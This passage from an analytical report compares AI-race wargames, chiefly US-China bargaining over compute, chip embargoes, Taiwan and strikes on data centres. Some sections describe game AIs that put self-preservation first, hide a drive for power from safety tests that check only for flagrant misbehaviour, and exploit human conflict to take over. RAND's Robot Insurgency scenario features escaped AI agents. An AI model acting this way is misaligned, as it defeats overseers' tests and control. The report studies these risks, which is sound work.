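When the lagging side could not catch up, it sometimes tried to stop the leader. The facilitators called these teams "bad losers". In their example, China and Tencent launch a joint cyber operation against Alphabet after learning that it is about to build radically transformative AI. They aim to halt the project or, if Alphabet succeeds anyway, to put China in a position to steal the result. Gruetzemacher and colleagues give only rough frequencies for such behaviour. In the preprint's summary, they write that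 races "often" divide the players into national blocs, with the loser turning to military action, while the published article's more detailed entry reports attacks of any kind in "quite a few games".

The authors explain the attacks by arguing that, without a treaty guaranteeing its independence, a state may see a rival's deployment of the most advanced AI as a threat to its existence and feel justified in taking extreme risks to prevent it. Safety could also be a motive, since China was more likely to respond with force when two American companies were racing each other and neglecting safety. The 2021 game was similar in that China struck after Alphabet had openly broken an agreement to hold back.

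Another, less dramatic explanation is that players in the final turn know the game is about to end, so, unlike a real government, they won't have to live with the consequences of an attack.

In the facilitators' experience, military conflict never improved a game's outcome. It destroyed data centres, killed or scattered researchers, and gave the survivors a reason to deploy their systems in a hurry. Such attacks reduce the existing stock of compute, whereas a chip embargo or a blockade of Taiwan leaves it intact. The facilitators also found that an open military build-up could be less destabilising than a build-up of cyber power, probably because teams could increase their cyber power in secret. The games left them much more worried that a country losing a real AI race might start a war.

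### Joining forces at home and bargaining late

China's government and its technology company usually played as one team. The facilitators presented them as separate, but the players sat together for most of their turns and planned their actions jointly, unprompted. Chinese teams often nationalised the company, Tencent or Baidu, late in the game.

American teams moved in the same direction with less success. The US government spent early turns trying to persuade companies to cooperate, and generally had to offer something in return, such as favourable regulation. Full nationalisation was rare. More often, the government formed a partnership with a company late in the game, giving it military protection while the company kept the final decision on deploying its most advanced AI. American companies acted without their government's knowledge much more often than Chinese ones.

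Unity helps a side with less research capacity because its government and company can put all their resources into the same project. The authors found nationalisation "often advantageous for China" and thought it made the Chinese side more stable when a crisis came at the end of the game. But part of this advantage came from the facilitators, who made it easier for China to nationalise companies than for the US. The players' habit of sitting together is better evidence of how they saw the Chinese system, because no rule required it.

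Negotiations tended to come late. They were more common when players portrayed the leaders of China and the US realistically, but the two sides were short of time and usually failed to find terms both could accept. Even when they signed an agreement, one side often broke it, and the game ended in a cyber or military conflict. In the few games with an agreement to slow down or to develop the most advanced AI jointly, at least one team with a large research capacity usually defected. The leader could therefore be the one to cheat, and a lagging side takes a serious risk if it gives up its means of attack in exchange for a promise.

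The facilitators concluded that a good agreement would have to guarantee the independence of both democratic and non-democratic states after one of them had built radically transformative AI. They admit this is hard to enforce. China might promise to let Western countries develop their own systems, then break its word once it had won. To prevent that, both sides would need to inspect each other's most sensitive technology while it was still being built. The best results came when teams recognised the problem early and built trust over several turns, but even then the facilitators usually rolled a die to decide the ending.

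### China and safety

Chinese teams took AI safety at least as seriously as the US government did, and both took it more seriously than the companies. They put research capacity into safety, or had Tencent do so, and raised the subject with American companies. The paper describes China as relatively rational and consistent in reducing the risk of catastrophe, while American policy could change abruptly after an election. When China won the race, it had often reduced the safety risks as far as the game allowed. The three facilitators describe themselves as strongly committed to Western values, but partly for this reason they became more accepting over the years of the idea that China might win, especially if an agreement protected the independence of Western states.

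This finding may reflect the players more than China, since many of them were already interested in AI safety. At least one team championed safety in almost every game, and the paper suggests the cause could be a player's personal bias or a cynical attempt to gain soft power. A lagging side has another reason to champion safety, because every researcher the leader moves to safety work is one fewer working to extend its lead. In 2021 China's player appealed for responsible cooperation while secretly building up the cyber power that later won him the game.

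The teams were concerned about safety, but not enough to delay deploying radically transformative AI. In almost every game, the facilitator explicitly offered the team about to deploy it the option of waiting because of imminent safety concerns, and no team, Chinese or American, chose to wait.

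## The AI Futures Project exercise: a cautious America and a cautious China

The AI Futures Project has run sessions of its exercise in which one government wants from the first turn to stop the race. The cautious government was the United States, which led in compute, in one session and China, which was behind, in another.

### How the exercise works

The exercise builds on *AI 2027*, a scenario the project published in 2025. In it, a fictional American company called OpenBrain concentrates on AIs that can speed up AI research. Other companies are three to nine months behind, and OpenBrain is also racing China, whose leading company is the fictional DeepCent. *Help the AI 2027 team make an online AGI wargame*, a call for software developers, describes taking people through a similar story in roles such as the US president, China or the head of the leading AI company. The project hopes that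 millions will eventually play online, with language models filling the other roles.

In *A crisis simulation changed how I think about AI risk*, the AI researcher Steven Adler describes a session with a dozen people. Two played the US president and his chief of staff, and one represented the entire AI safety community. Each half-hour round covered a few months. Adler played the AI system, which became more capable every round at the pace forecast in *AI 2027*. If a facilitator kept strictly to that pace, a chip embargo could change who had advanced AI but not when it arrived.

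Adler began by rolling dice to determine his character's values, and got an AI that would put its own preservation above doing what was right for humanity. In this exercise, unlike in Intelligence Rising, a player can take the role of an unsafe AI, and may want the governments' chips as much as the governments do.

The project does not appear to have published a full set of rules. One reader of the call for developers complained that the public material said very little about the mechanics, and a commenter on *Thoughts on AI safety megagame design*, another designer's plan for a larger AI game, also wanted to learn the rules. A player in the same discussion said the AI Futures game lasted more than six hours, and wished that its outcomes had depended less on the game master's quick, improvised rulings. As in Intelligence Rising, the effect of a move against someone's chips seems to depend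 largely on the person running the session.

### Compute as a population of AIs

People involved in the session with a cautious China later said that the AIs running in OpenAI's data centres made up 20% of all the AIs in the world at the start, and a little over 50% at one point. They also said the five largest AI factions had about 90% of the world's compute, money and access to powerful people.

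In this exercise, players use compute both to train the next model and to run AIs that can do research, break into computers or persuade people. The number of AIs they can run depends on how many chips they have. In Intelligence Rising, players can make up for lost chips by hiring researchers, but that helps much less here once AIs do most of the research.

The published comments don't explain how OpenAI's share grew. It could have taken over computing power from others, for example with the US government's help, or everyone else could have lost chips. If OpenAI kept 20 units of compute while the other 80 units fell to 20, it would have half the world's compute without gaining any chips. China might lose no compute in the first case, but would probably lose a great deal in the second.

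Control of the computers could also change within a company. During a power struggle at an American AI laboratory, it mattered who physically controlled the machines and who wrote the system prompt, the standing instructions that an AI receives before it starts work. The AIs' goals included following OpenAI's published rules for its models, which the players interpreted as putting principles such as human rights above the system prompt. AIs with different prompts often came into conflict. A lagging side might therefore gain more from an agent in the right data centre than from years of building chip factories.

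### Two cautious governments

A participant in both sessions has publicly compared them without revealing who played which part. In the first session, the US government was more worried about AI, and more competent, than the organisers expect the real one to be. It led an international agreement to pause AI for as long as possible. China accepted, and the humans won easily because the pause held.

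That session resembled Plan A, the project's proposal for what the two governments should do. Axios' *First look* (2026) reported that the plan, published in July, called for a "verified slowdown" that would delay superintelligence, AI far more capable than people, until 2040. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* presents the plan as a recommendation, not a prediction. In the plan's scenario, superintelligence would have arrived in 2030 if the two governments had not stepped in.

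Scott Alexander, a blogger who wrote some of the text, describes the deal in *Introducing Plan A* (2026). The US and China take joint control of the supply of new chips, locate existing chips, and put both in data centres that each side can inspect. The project estimates that inspectors could find 98.5% of existing chips, and that a country secretly using the remaining 1.5% would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage.

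In the second session, "Optimal China", the worried and competent government was China's, and it regarded both an AI catastrophe and American dominance in AI as unacceptable. The players for the leading companies, the safety community and Europe behaved roughly as the organisers expect their real counterparts to. China could lead the US on safety and put all its resources into closing the compute gap, but it had nothing to offer an American side that was winning and cared little about losing control of its AIs.

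The AIs won that game easily. They had a strong desire for power, limited by some ethical constraints. The American laboratories' safety tests missed this because they mostly checked for flagrant misbehaviour, which these AIs would have avoided anyway. As the AIs became more persuasive, everyone with influence needed AI advisers to keep up. The AIs used any conflict between people to advance their own goals, and the unresolved race between the US and China created plenty of it.

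### What each side gets without a deal

In the Plan A session, the US expected that without a deal it would win the race, though it accepted some risk that its AIs would take over. China expected to lose, so it was willing to accept almost any deal that gave it a share of the future. *Introducing Plan A* argues similarly that an enforced tie would be an improvement for China, because China shares many of America's worries about AI and is also behind.

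An example with invented numbers shows why it matters which side is cautious. A country gets 100 points if it alone controls the future of AI, and none if its rival wins or AIs take over. The US has enough compute to give it a 90% chance of winning the race if AIs don't take over. A cautious government puts the risk of a takeover during a race at 60%, and an unworried one puts it at 5%. A cautious US therefore expects 36 points from racing (100 × 40% × 90%), while an unworried US expects 85.5. If a deal removes the risk of a takeover and splits the 100 points between the two countries, each will sign only if its share is larger than what it expects from the race.

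| Situation | Least the US would accept | Least China would accept |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious US, unworried China, US has a 90% chance of winning | 36 | 9.5 |
| Unworried US, cautious China, US has a 90% chance of winning | 85.5 | 4 |
| Unworried US, cautious China, each has a 50% chance of winning | 47.5 | 20 |

Becoming cautious lowers the minimum America would accept by 49.5 points but China's by only 5.5, because China expected so little from the race. If the US is cautious, the two can agree on an equal split or many other divisions. If only China is cautious, a deal is still possible if the US gets about 90 points and China 10. But China in this session would not tolerate American dominance, which ruled out the only terms an unworried US would accept. The last row shows the effect of compute. If the two sides had equal chances of winning, even an unworried US would accept an equal split.

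The leading side can also slow the race by itself. Daniel Kokotajlo, a co-author of both scenarios, says in an interview with Luisa Rodriguez (*AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*) that the US should regulate its own companies first and then invite China to match it. He argues that Chinese progress depends largely on American progress, so slowing the US slows China too. But if a cautious China stops its own research, the American companies carry on and their lead grows.

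American influence over other countries also helped. China could not persuade even economic partners such as Brazil to support its counterproposal, because they were afraid to oppose the US. The participant mentions this while discussing Plan A, but it would have hurt China in either session.

The point table assumes that both sides keep the deal. Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, notes that Plan A's authors see about a 48% chance of the agreement collapsing or becoming seriously impaired within ten years. Kokotajlo argues that a collapse would be more dangerous than never having made a deal, because the world would have accumulated perhaps 10 or 100 times as much compute in the meantime and the renewed race would go faster. Under Plan A, the new data centres would be destroyed if the deal broke down. Each side could hold a switch that disables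 the other's chips, or they could build in third countries, with American data centres in Mongolia and Chinese ones in Canada, where an attack would not necessarily start a world war. Such a switch would give a lagging side valuable protection against a leader that abandoned the deal.

Friedman mainly objects that a scenario cannot test a policy if it assumes the political change the policy needs. Alexander acknowledges that the authors chose to make America wise in Plan A, while its rivals have to behave believably. The session has the same limitation. It offers some evidence about how China might respond to a generous American proposal, but none about whether a US president would make one.

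### Whether China could have played more boldly

Kokotajlo thought China had been too timid in the second session. He accepted that its position was difficult, but wanted to run the scenario again to see whether China could win by pressing harder for a deal early.

China had little time for anything else. The session began about nine months before superintelligence, whereas an Intelligence Rising game covers 8 to 12 years. In the invented example used earlier, the US has 4 million chips and China has 1 million. If China doubles its domestic production from 100,000 to 200,000 chips a year on the first day, after nine months it has only 75,000 more chips than it would have had otherwise. The US adds 1.5 million in the same period, bringing its total to 5.5 million. A new factory would take years to build, so putting resources into compute at this stage can hardly work for China.

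The real gap may be wider than in this example. Carnegie Endowment (2026) found that almost three-quarters of the world's advanced AI computing clusters were in the United States in May 2025. In a published model of attacks on AI infrastructure, China starts with about 14% of global compute, and tighter controls on imports, smuggling and rental are assumed to reduce this to 9%.

An earlier start would give China more time to build or buy chips and make the US less sure of winning, but both governments would have less evidence that the danger was real. A Chinese proposal in the last nine months might be easier to believe, but by then the American government could expect to win.

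In a game adapted from the AI Futures exercise, China had more success with foreign partners. Sentient Futures' *AGI animals wargame* describes how 19 leaders of the animal welfare movement played it in Warsaw in September 2025. The scenario began in January 2029 and lasted four rounds. When the US tightened its chip export controls, China sped up domestic compute production and signed a deal with the European Union for chip components. The organisers don't report how much compute this added. An agreement to pause AI soon collapsed, China stockpiled food, and the last round ended with signs of a coming world war.

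China in that run found a way around American pressure, which the cautious China did not. But the players' main concern was animal welfare, and they may have given little thought to whether Europe would defy Washington over chips. The organisers write that all their runs moved towards conflict between the US and China.

A bolder China could also have used threats. In the point table, anything that reduces America's chance of winning has the same effect on the minimum it would accept as a smaller compute lead. If China could credibly threaten to destroy enough American data centres to make the race even, an unworried US would have reason to accept an equal split. The threat's value depends on how much an attack would damage American AI research.

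### The missile strikes

At one point in the Optimal China session, non-nuclear missiles destroyed data centres containing much of the world's compute. The published account doesn't identify the attacker or give the number of chips lost. It reports that Taiwan, the largest source of new compute, became even more important because each month of its production was now a larger share of the world's compute.

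In the earlier example, the US and China together have 5 million chips, and Taiwan makes 2.3 million a year for the two countries, or about 192,000 a month.

| Share of chips destroyed | Chips left | A month of Taiwanese production, as a share of chips left | Months of production needed to replace the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.0 million | 4% | 0 |
| 50% | 2.5 million | 8% | 13 |
| 80% | 1.0 million | 19% | 21 |
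| 90% | 0.5 million | 38% | 23 |

After a strike destroys 90% of the chip stock, Taiwan still makes as many chips as before, but each month's production is ten times as large relative to the remaining stock. A country that receives three months of deliveries can more than double the surviving stock.

Suppose next that the missiles hit only American data centres and destroy 80% of their chips. The US now has 800,000 and China has 1 million. If Taiwan keeps supplying both, the US adds about 167,000 chips a month and China adds 33,000, including those it makes itself, so the US regains the lead after six weeks. If China also blockades Taiwan, the US stays at 800,000 and China keeps its lead. An attack on data centres therefore gives China a strong reason to act against Taiwan as well, and the US a strong reason to defend it.

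This calculation assumes that the US has somewhere to install the new chips. Missiles also destroy buildings, power connections and cooling equipment. If those take longer to replace than the chips, deliveries from Taiwan would matter less at first.

The installed stock of chips can lose its value without an attack. The participant suggests that a much more efficient kind of AI might need a new type of chip. The installed chips would still work, but the race would depend on who got the new ones, and Taiwan would become as important as it became after the missile strikes. A designer could test this with an inject that makes the leader's old chips nearly useless. That change might give a lagging side a better opening than an attack would.

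### How much delay an attack could cause

The published model of attacks on AI infrastructure estimates how long the US or China would take to recover. It calculates when a country will reach a target level of effective compute, which combines the amount of computing with the efficiency of the algorithms. It then removes some of the country's chips, its future supply or both, and calculates the date again. Better algorithms can make up for some of the missing chips, but algorithm research also slows when there is less compute for experiments.

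Destroying between 50% and 90% of a country's compute in a single attack barely changes the date. A country adds more compute each year than it did the year before, so if it keeps building, it soon makes up the loss. Attacks on chip factories can cause a delay almost ten times as long, but only if they come early. By the time AI is powerful enough to frighten a government into attacking, the leader has already installed most of the chips it needs.

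Combining the two attacks makes the damage to the factories matter for longer, because the defender then depends on chips it has not yet received. This supports what the players noticed about Taiwan. The longest delays come from damaging the factories, destroying 90% of existing compute, and then destroying 90% of new compute every month.

The defender can respond by giving its surviving chips to its leading company. The model assumes that the government transfers 90% of them and that the company uses them all for AI research, including those that had been serving customers. This nearly cancels the effect of a combined attack on data centres and factories.

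A rough calculation with figures from the game shows how. If OpenAI has 20% of the world's compute and the US has 75%, OpenAI has about 27% of the American total. In the model, customers use 37% of a leading company's compute, which leaves OpenAI about 17% of American compute for research. An attack that destroys 80% of all American chips leaves 20%. If Washington then transfers 90% of those to OpenAI, the company has 18% of the original total. OpenAI would have slightly more compute for research than before the attack, and American businesses would have almost none. A blockade of Taiwan could be even more counterproductive if it frightened Washington into the same transfer, because the installed chips would still be intact.

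In the model, no attack made in the last year before superintelligence delays it by more than three years. Since the AI Futures session began within that last year, the same limit would apply to a Chinese attack in the game. Even one extra year would be valuable to a side with only nine months left, because it would more than double the time for negotiation. But the US would probably use that year to move its research into protected military sites, and would have less reason to trust China in any talks.

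China is also in a worse position to attack than the US. It would have to hit more targets, and its armed forces are less able to reach across an ocean. China also relies on legal and smuggled imports from Nvidia, so damaging the factories that supply America would cut off many of its own chips. If the US struck back in proportion, China would end up further behind. A threat to attack could still win concessions from an American government that feared the loss of life or a nuclear war, but on these estimates China could not rely on the damage to American AI to make the threat effective.

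The model and the game share some assumptions, so their agreement about Taiwan is weaker evidence than it seems. The model takes its milestones and estimates of software progress from the AI Futures Project. It also assumes that the defender keeps racing and pays for new data centres. But private investors and insurers might refuse to replace buildings an enemy had just destroyed, and if the government did not step in, a single attack could then cause a longer delay than the model estimates.

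## RAND's Day After AGI exercises: China written into the script

In both AI Futures sessions, someone played China and could accept a deal, refuse it or propose another. RAND's Day After AGI exercises have no China player. Participants act as senior American officials and learn what China has done from briefings RAND wrote beforehand. The exercises can show how Americans respond to a rival, but not how the rival would behave. They also cover a situation that arose only occasionally in the other games, in which the United States is behind or fears it soon will be.

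### How a session works

RAND publishes the results in a series of reports named after Infinite Potential, the platform it uses to run the exercises. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes the format most fully and reports on a scenario called Robot Insurgency. Ten to 16 people, who don't need to prepare, spend two hours simulating a meeting of the Principals Committee, the cabinet-level group of the National Security Council that advises the president. The facilitator plays the National Security Advisor and leads the discussion. Each participant represents the interests of a particular post, but doesn't have to stick to them or imitate anyone who has held it.

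A session has two turns. At the start of each, an expert briefs the group on the crisis and answers questions. Participants discuss what the United States should try to achieve, consider courses of action drawn up by their fictional staffs, and agree on advice for the president. The crisis usually gets worse in the second turn, and the facilitator asks them what they now think of their first response. Some groups also work backwards from the crisis to find out what could have prevented it.

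RAND writes the second briefing in advance, so the format doesn't need adjudication of the kind used in Intelligence Rising. If a group recommends in the first turn that the United States stop China from buying any more AI chips, nobody has to work out how many chips this would keep from China. China cannot smuggle chips, stop mineral exports or offer to negotiate unless the script includes it. By contrast, in CSIS's *Red Kraken*, a July 2026 exercise with members of Congress, an AI agent trained on Chinese doctrine and past cyber operations played China.

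RAND sets its crises 12 to 18 months in the future. Participants assume that technology and world politics have barely changed, except where the script says otherwise. In practice, this means each country has roughly the chips it has in reality, and the current export controls still apply. Groups that play the same script at different times can therefore face different chip policies. RAND completed the six runs of its Two Moonshots scenario before President Trump announced in December 2025 that China could buy Nvidia's H200. A group playing it now would have to consider that exception and the November 2026 rule on overseas data centres.

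Notetakers record the discussion. RAND's analysts then look for the questions that decisions depended on, the capabilities that participants wished the government had, and the plans, or "playbooks", that it should write in advance. In a post about the series, RAND researcher Girven describes the goal as "not prediction but preparedness". By autumn 2025, RAND had run 52 sessions using nine scenarios, totaling more than 1,400 player hours. This works out at 13 or 14 people per session. RAND's *Center for the Geopolitics of AGI* now reports hundreds of simulations.

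Many of the exercises have little to do with a race against China. *Infinite Potential* (Shenk, Girven and colleagues, 2026) covers 26 games about economic disruption, and a second *Infinite Potential* report (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) covers ten exercises about a pandemic caused by an AI-generated virus. The method has also spread to Europe. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes exercises in which senior officials from Germany, the Netherlands and France played cabinet members. The Dutch officials played their own government, which has a say over ASML's exports and is not represented in Intelligence Rising, but their crisis was about AI safety and cyber misuse.

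### What repeating a scenario can show

The "Day After" method is older than the current interest in AI. According to RAND's *Strategic Information Warfare*, researchers had used it to study nuclear proliferation before applying it to cyber conflict in 1995. They ran the 1995 exercise, in which the United States and its allies fought Iran, six times in five months and refined their ideas after each run.

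RAND still adjusts its exercises between runs. Smith and colleagues made small changes to the Robot Insurgency scenario and its staff options to sharpen the discussion. This is sensible if the aim is to understand an unfamiliar problem, but it makes the runs harder to compare. If the last group favours an option that the first group ignored, the reason could be the people or the new wording. RAND plans to look for trends across many runs of a scenario before judging which policies are best.

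The participants also varied widely between sessions. Current or former government officials, including seven who had been principals, filled 17 of the 50 places in the four Robot Insurgency sessions, and analysts from RAND and elsewhere filled the other 33. All 11 participants in the fourth session had government experience, while nine of the 12 in the third were junior analysts. A recommendation from the fourth session is therefore much better evidence of what a real Principals Committee might do than one from the third.

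Even the officials were not a typical sample, because RAND began with people whose offices dealt with AI policy, then added people from agencies that AGI might affect and others who had expressed an interest. They had far more experience of American government than the students and AI researchers who played many of the Intelligence Rising games, but they probably also took the possibility of AGI more seriously than most officials would.

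### Two Moonshots

Two Moonshots is the scenario that deals most directly with the race. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) summarises six runs of it. In the first turn, American intelligence agencies report that the Chinese Communist Party has decided to spend $200 billion on a programme to achieve AGI within 12 months. In the second, a leading American AI company says that it has crossed a performance threshold that it considers AGI, and asks the government for direct support.

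The participants first had to decide whether to believe the technical claims about how close AGI was. China's timetable implied one, and the American company made one openly. AGI also has no agreed definition. Some people use the term for an AI that can do every intellectual task at least as well as a person, and others for one that can rapidly become much more capable than people. Participants' definitions affected how much time they thought the government had to act.

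Chip supply would be a good check on China's timetable. If each AI chip costs $50,000, including its share of the data centre, China's $200 billion would pay for 4 million chips. In the invented example used throughout this report, China has 1 million chips and receives 400,000 a year without an embargo, or 100,000 with one. A year's deliveries would cost $20 billion without an embargo and $5 billion with one. The rest of the money could pay for researchers, new factories, smuggling or rented computing abroad, but a new factory would not produce chips within 12 months. An official who knew these figures would ask where the chips were coming from before worrying about the budget.

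The script specifies the programme's funding and deadline, but participants would have to rely on their own knowledge of China's chip supply to judge whether the programme could succeed. Two groups with different assumptions could reach opposite conclusions from the same briefing.

### Capital, energy and data

Participants debated what was holding American AI companies back. They often recommended investing capital and relaxing energy regulations. They also saw opportunities to give AI laboratories access to proprietary, sensitive or even classified data.

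In RAND's summary of the exercise, Predd and colleagues don't mention chips or export controls, or list the options in the staff papers. The participants may well have discussed both chips and export controls, since much of any new capital would go on chips, and some participants wanted to counter China's progress, for which tighter export controls are an obvious tool. But the recommendations in the summary are about helping American companies, and each would affect compute differently over the scenario's 12 months.

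| Measure | What it could change within a year | What it would leave unchanged |
|---|---|---|
| Capital for a leading American company | The company's share of new chips | The number of chips that existing factories can make |
| Looser energy regulation | How many delivered chips the company can power | The number of chips delivered |
| Access to government data | What the company can train its models on | The amount of computing power |
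| Tighter chip export controls (not in RAND's summary) | China's supply of new chips | The chips China already has |

More money adds little to total American compute if chip factories are already working at full capacity. In the example, the United States receives 2 million new chips a year. If Washington gives one company $50 billion, the company can buy 1 million of them, but most would otherwise have gone to other buyers. The money mainly concentrates American compute in one laboratory. That might still be what the participants wanted, since a single company was asking for help.

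Energy could matter more. If the United States had enough electricity for only 1.5 million of its 2 million new chips, faster permits could bring another 500,000 into use, more than the 300,000 chips a year that an embargo takes from China in the example. If electricity were plentiful, the permits would add nothing. To choose between helping American companies and restricting Chinese ones, officials would need to know which resource was scarce in each country.

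Whether participants got this right did not affect any of the exercise's outcomes. In Two Moonshots, the American company announces its breakthrough in the second turn whatever the participants recommended in the first. In Intelligence Rising, by contrast, a team that invests in the wrong thing rolls fewer dice.

### Whether being first matters

Participants also debated how China could harm American security if it reached AGI first. They wanted the government to be able to assess quickly whether the first country to reach AGI would gain a lasting advantage. Those who thought it would were more willing to take aggressive action, even though this meant bypassing the government's normal procedures.

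Part of the answer depends on compute. Suppose China achieves AGI 12 months into an embargo, when it has 1.1 million chips, and an American company does so six months later. By then the United States has 7 million chips and China has 1.15 million. If one chip can run one AI worker, China has been the only country with AI workers for six months, with about a million of them, but the United States can now run six times as many as China. China's advantage lasts only if its AIs achieve something decisive in those six months, such as disabling American data centres or making a further breakthrough.

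If the American company reaches AGI first, as it claims to have done in the second turn, its position is stronger. China might steal the model within weeks, but it could run only about a sixth as many copies. A lead in chips can therefore outlast a lead in algorithms. This is a reason for Washington not to panic if China's programme succeeds. It is also a reason to take model theft less seriously than the Intelligence Rising players had to, since their rules did not limit how widely a team with few chips could use a stolen system.

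### A race or an understanding with China

The participants disagreed about what the United States should do. Those who worried more about falling behind China than about threats to humanity recommended speeding up American AI or countering China's, while those who emphasised safety were willing to give up some of America's advantage to reach an understanding with the Chinese government.

A similar divide appeared between the two AI Futures sessions, with the American government cautious in one and unworried in the other. Two Moonshots suggests that both attitudes would be present in the same meeting. Which prevailed could then depend on who happened to hold the senior posts that year.

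Without a Chinese player, the exercise could not test whether China would agree to an entente. China's $200 billion programme might also change the terms. In the point table used for the AI Futures sessions, an unworried China with a 10% chance of winning the race would accept a deal worth as little as 9.5 of the 100 points. If the programme convinced China's leaders that they had an even chance, they would want at least 47.5. A cautious United States that agreed with that estimate would accept as little as 20, so the two could still make a deal, but China would get much more out of it.

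China might therefore announce such a programme partly to improve its bargaining position, whether or not it had the chips to carry it out. A player in charge of China could try this and see how the Americans reacted. But in RAND's script, the news comes from American intelligence, and the participants can only guess at what Beijing wants.

Participants also recognised that some measures to help American AI could undermine stability between the United States and China. For example, a rush to put American laboratories under military protection might convince China that it had little time left to act. In the games of Intelligence Rising, the lagging side sometimes attacked the leader for similar reasons. Because China's actions were scripted in the RAND exercises, participants could worry about such an attack but never had to respond to one they had provoked.

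### When China might be the attacker

Robot Insurgency shows how much American decisions can depend on what people believe about China, even when China has done nothing. In the first turn, a huge cyberattack on vehicles, drones, robots and infrastructure kills 26 people in Los Angeles and causes disruption across the United States. Nobody knows who is responsible. A week later, the participants learn that uncontrolled AI agents carried out the attack and are spreading through computer systems worldwide.

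In all four sessions, the participants tried to work out who was behind the attack. If China was responsible, they considered it an act of war and wanted a forceful response to prevent Chinese action elsewhere, such as in the Taiwan Strait. If an AI had escaped control, they wanted China's help to lock down networks quickly. They recognised that the United States could not easily do both, since mobilising against China around Taiwan would make close cooperation very difficult.

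In Intelligence Rising, a crisis over Taiwan typically began with a Chinese move. Here the American participants themselves raised the possibility of a Taiwan crisis, in response to an attack on Los Angeles. Smith and colleagues don't connect this to chips, but a confrontation over Taiwan would put the supply of new AI chips at risk whatever its cause. A real Chinese government that saw American forces mobilising over an attack it hadn't carried out might deny responsibility, offer evidence or move its own forces, but the script moves straight on to the discovery of the AI agents.

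Compute appears in this scenario as a danger. Participants looked for "no-regret" measures that would make sense whoever the attacker was, and one of these was to isolate data centres that might be compromised. In the example, the United States has 4 million chips. If it disconnected a quarter of them, it would lose the use of 1 million, as many as it receives in six months and as many as China has altogether. An attacker could cause this loss just by making the Americans doubt that their data centres were safe.

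This gives the lagging side an option that the other games largely overlook. A cyberattack might persuade the Americans to switch off the chips in their own data centres if nobody could trace it. A missile strike on those data centres risks war and, according to the published model of attacks on AI infrastructure, causes only a short delay if the United States keeps building. The shutdown would also be temporary, and a Chinese government would risk being identified as the attacker. RAND's participants wanted the US government to have much better tools for identifying attackers, which would make this tactic less attractive.

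### The United States as the lagging side

In another scenario, Cyber Surprise, which RAND also ran six times, the United States suddenly finds itself behind in AI for cyber operations. Participants favoured acquiring the rival's model or disrupting it, and building an American equivalent.

These responses closely resemble the thefts and attacks that Chinese teams turned to in Intelligence Rising when they were behind. American teams in that game sometimes did the same. This suggests that theft and sabotage come from being behind and are not peculiar to China. A government that discovers a dangerous gap wants to close it quickly, and copying or damaging the rival's system is usually faster than developing a new one.

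But the United States in Cyber Surprise trails in one use of AI, while China in most games is behind partly because it lacks chips. Unless the script changes the distribution of chips, the United States still has far more compute than China, as well as Nvidia and close relations with Taiwan. It can run an acquired or copied model on a large scale straight away, whereas the same theft would be worth less to China. Building an equivalent is also more realistic for a country that already has the data centres.

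If the United States lags behind China, it has another advantage because it can restrict China's chip supply. In the example, an embargo leaves China with 1.1 million chips after a year instead of 1.4 million, a 21% reduction. This could slow the development of China's next model, but it would not help against a cyberattack expected next week. If China lags, it has no equivalent to American export controls. It can withhold gallium and other minerals, or it can threaten Taiwan, which carries a much greater risk of war.

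The players' nationalities also limit the comparison. Americans made the choices in Cyber Surprise, and most of those who played China in Intelligence Rising were European or North American. Similar behaviour by the two lagging sides might reflect what Westerners interested in AI think a government should do when it falls behind. Chinese officials might make the same choices, but neither set of games tested that.

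RAND could separate some of these explanations by running two versions of the script. The United States would have a worse model than its rival in both, but more chips than the rival in one and fewer in the other. If participants relied more on sabotage and stopped recommending an American equivalent when they were short of chips, the shortage would be the likely cause, because the country and its officials would be the same in both versions. Former Chinese officials could then play both versions as members of their own government. If they also turned to sabotage only when chips were scarce, there would be much less reason to attribute a Chinese team's attacks to anything distinctive about China.

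## Breakwater and Contrary Sim: two newer games of rivalry

Breakwater, another RAND game, has a player on each side, unlike the Day After AGI exercises. Contrary Research, the research arm of the venture capital firm Contrary, made Contrary Sim for a retreat. The game has five teams, one of them China, and an AI system decides the outcome of their actions.

### Breakwater

*Exploring Instability Risks in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry* (2026), whose authors include RAND's Abby Doll, contains an overview of Breakwater and some initial observations. Two players lead rival AI powers and choose between investment, secrecy and attack, without knowing when a breakthrough will come. This outline comes from short summaries of the game, which don't cover how it measures investment, whether the two sides start equal, how many sessions RAND has run, or what led players to attack or hold back. The numbers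 below are therefore invented.

Not knowing when the leader will make its breakthrough puts pressure on the lagging side to act early. If the lagging side knew the breakthrough would come in the fifth turn, it could invest for four turns and attack at the last moment. If the leader instead has a 20% chance of a breakthrough every turn, the average wait is still five turns, but a player who lets three turns pass before attacking has a 49% chance of being too late.

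The three choices do not include a chip ban. The simplest way to add one would be to make the lagging side's investment less productive. Suppose the lagging side has a 10% chance of a breakthrough each turn, and a ban cuts this to 5%. A successful attack permanently halves the leader's chance, from 20% to 10%. A failed attack brings retaliation that ends the lagging side's programme.

| | Without a ban | With a ban |
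|---|---|---|
| Lagging side's chance of getting there first if both sides only invest | 29% | 17% |
| The same chance after a successful attack on the leader | 47% | 31% |
| How likely an attack must be to succeed before it is worth trying | 60% | 54% |

The ban makes an attack a little more tempting because the lagging side has less to lose. But the chance of success needed to justify an attack falls by only six percentage points, so the ban would provoke only a player who was already close to attacking. The calculation also ignores every harm of war except the lost programme.

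RAND's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* suggests that a real attack would fall well short of either threshold. It criticises MAIM, a proposal in which rival states deter each other from racing to superintelligence by threatening to sabotage each other's AI projects. It argues that the threat isn't credible because neither the US nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons. If Breakwater makes attacks much easier than that, its players will start wars that real governments would avoid. However, *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* presents a formal model of the race in which mutual sabotage is the expected outcome.

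The lagging side could also respond to a ban by obtaining chips through intermediaries and hiding how many it had, leaving the leader unsure whether the ban was working. A nervous leader might then assume the worst and attack first. A real leader would have the same problem. RAND doubts that intelligence on a rival's progress would ever be reliable enough to justify starting a war.

### Contrary Sim

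Contrary Research's *Contrary Sim* is set in a world based on the *AI 2027* scenario. The teams are the US government, the Chinese government, a coalition led by the European Union, and two fictional AI companies, OpenBrain and Prometheus. OpenBrain is the leading laboratory, while Prometheus focuses on safety and is running out of money.

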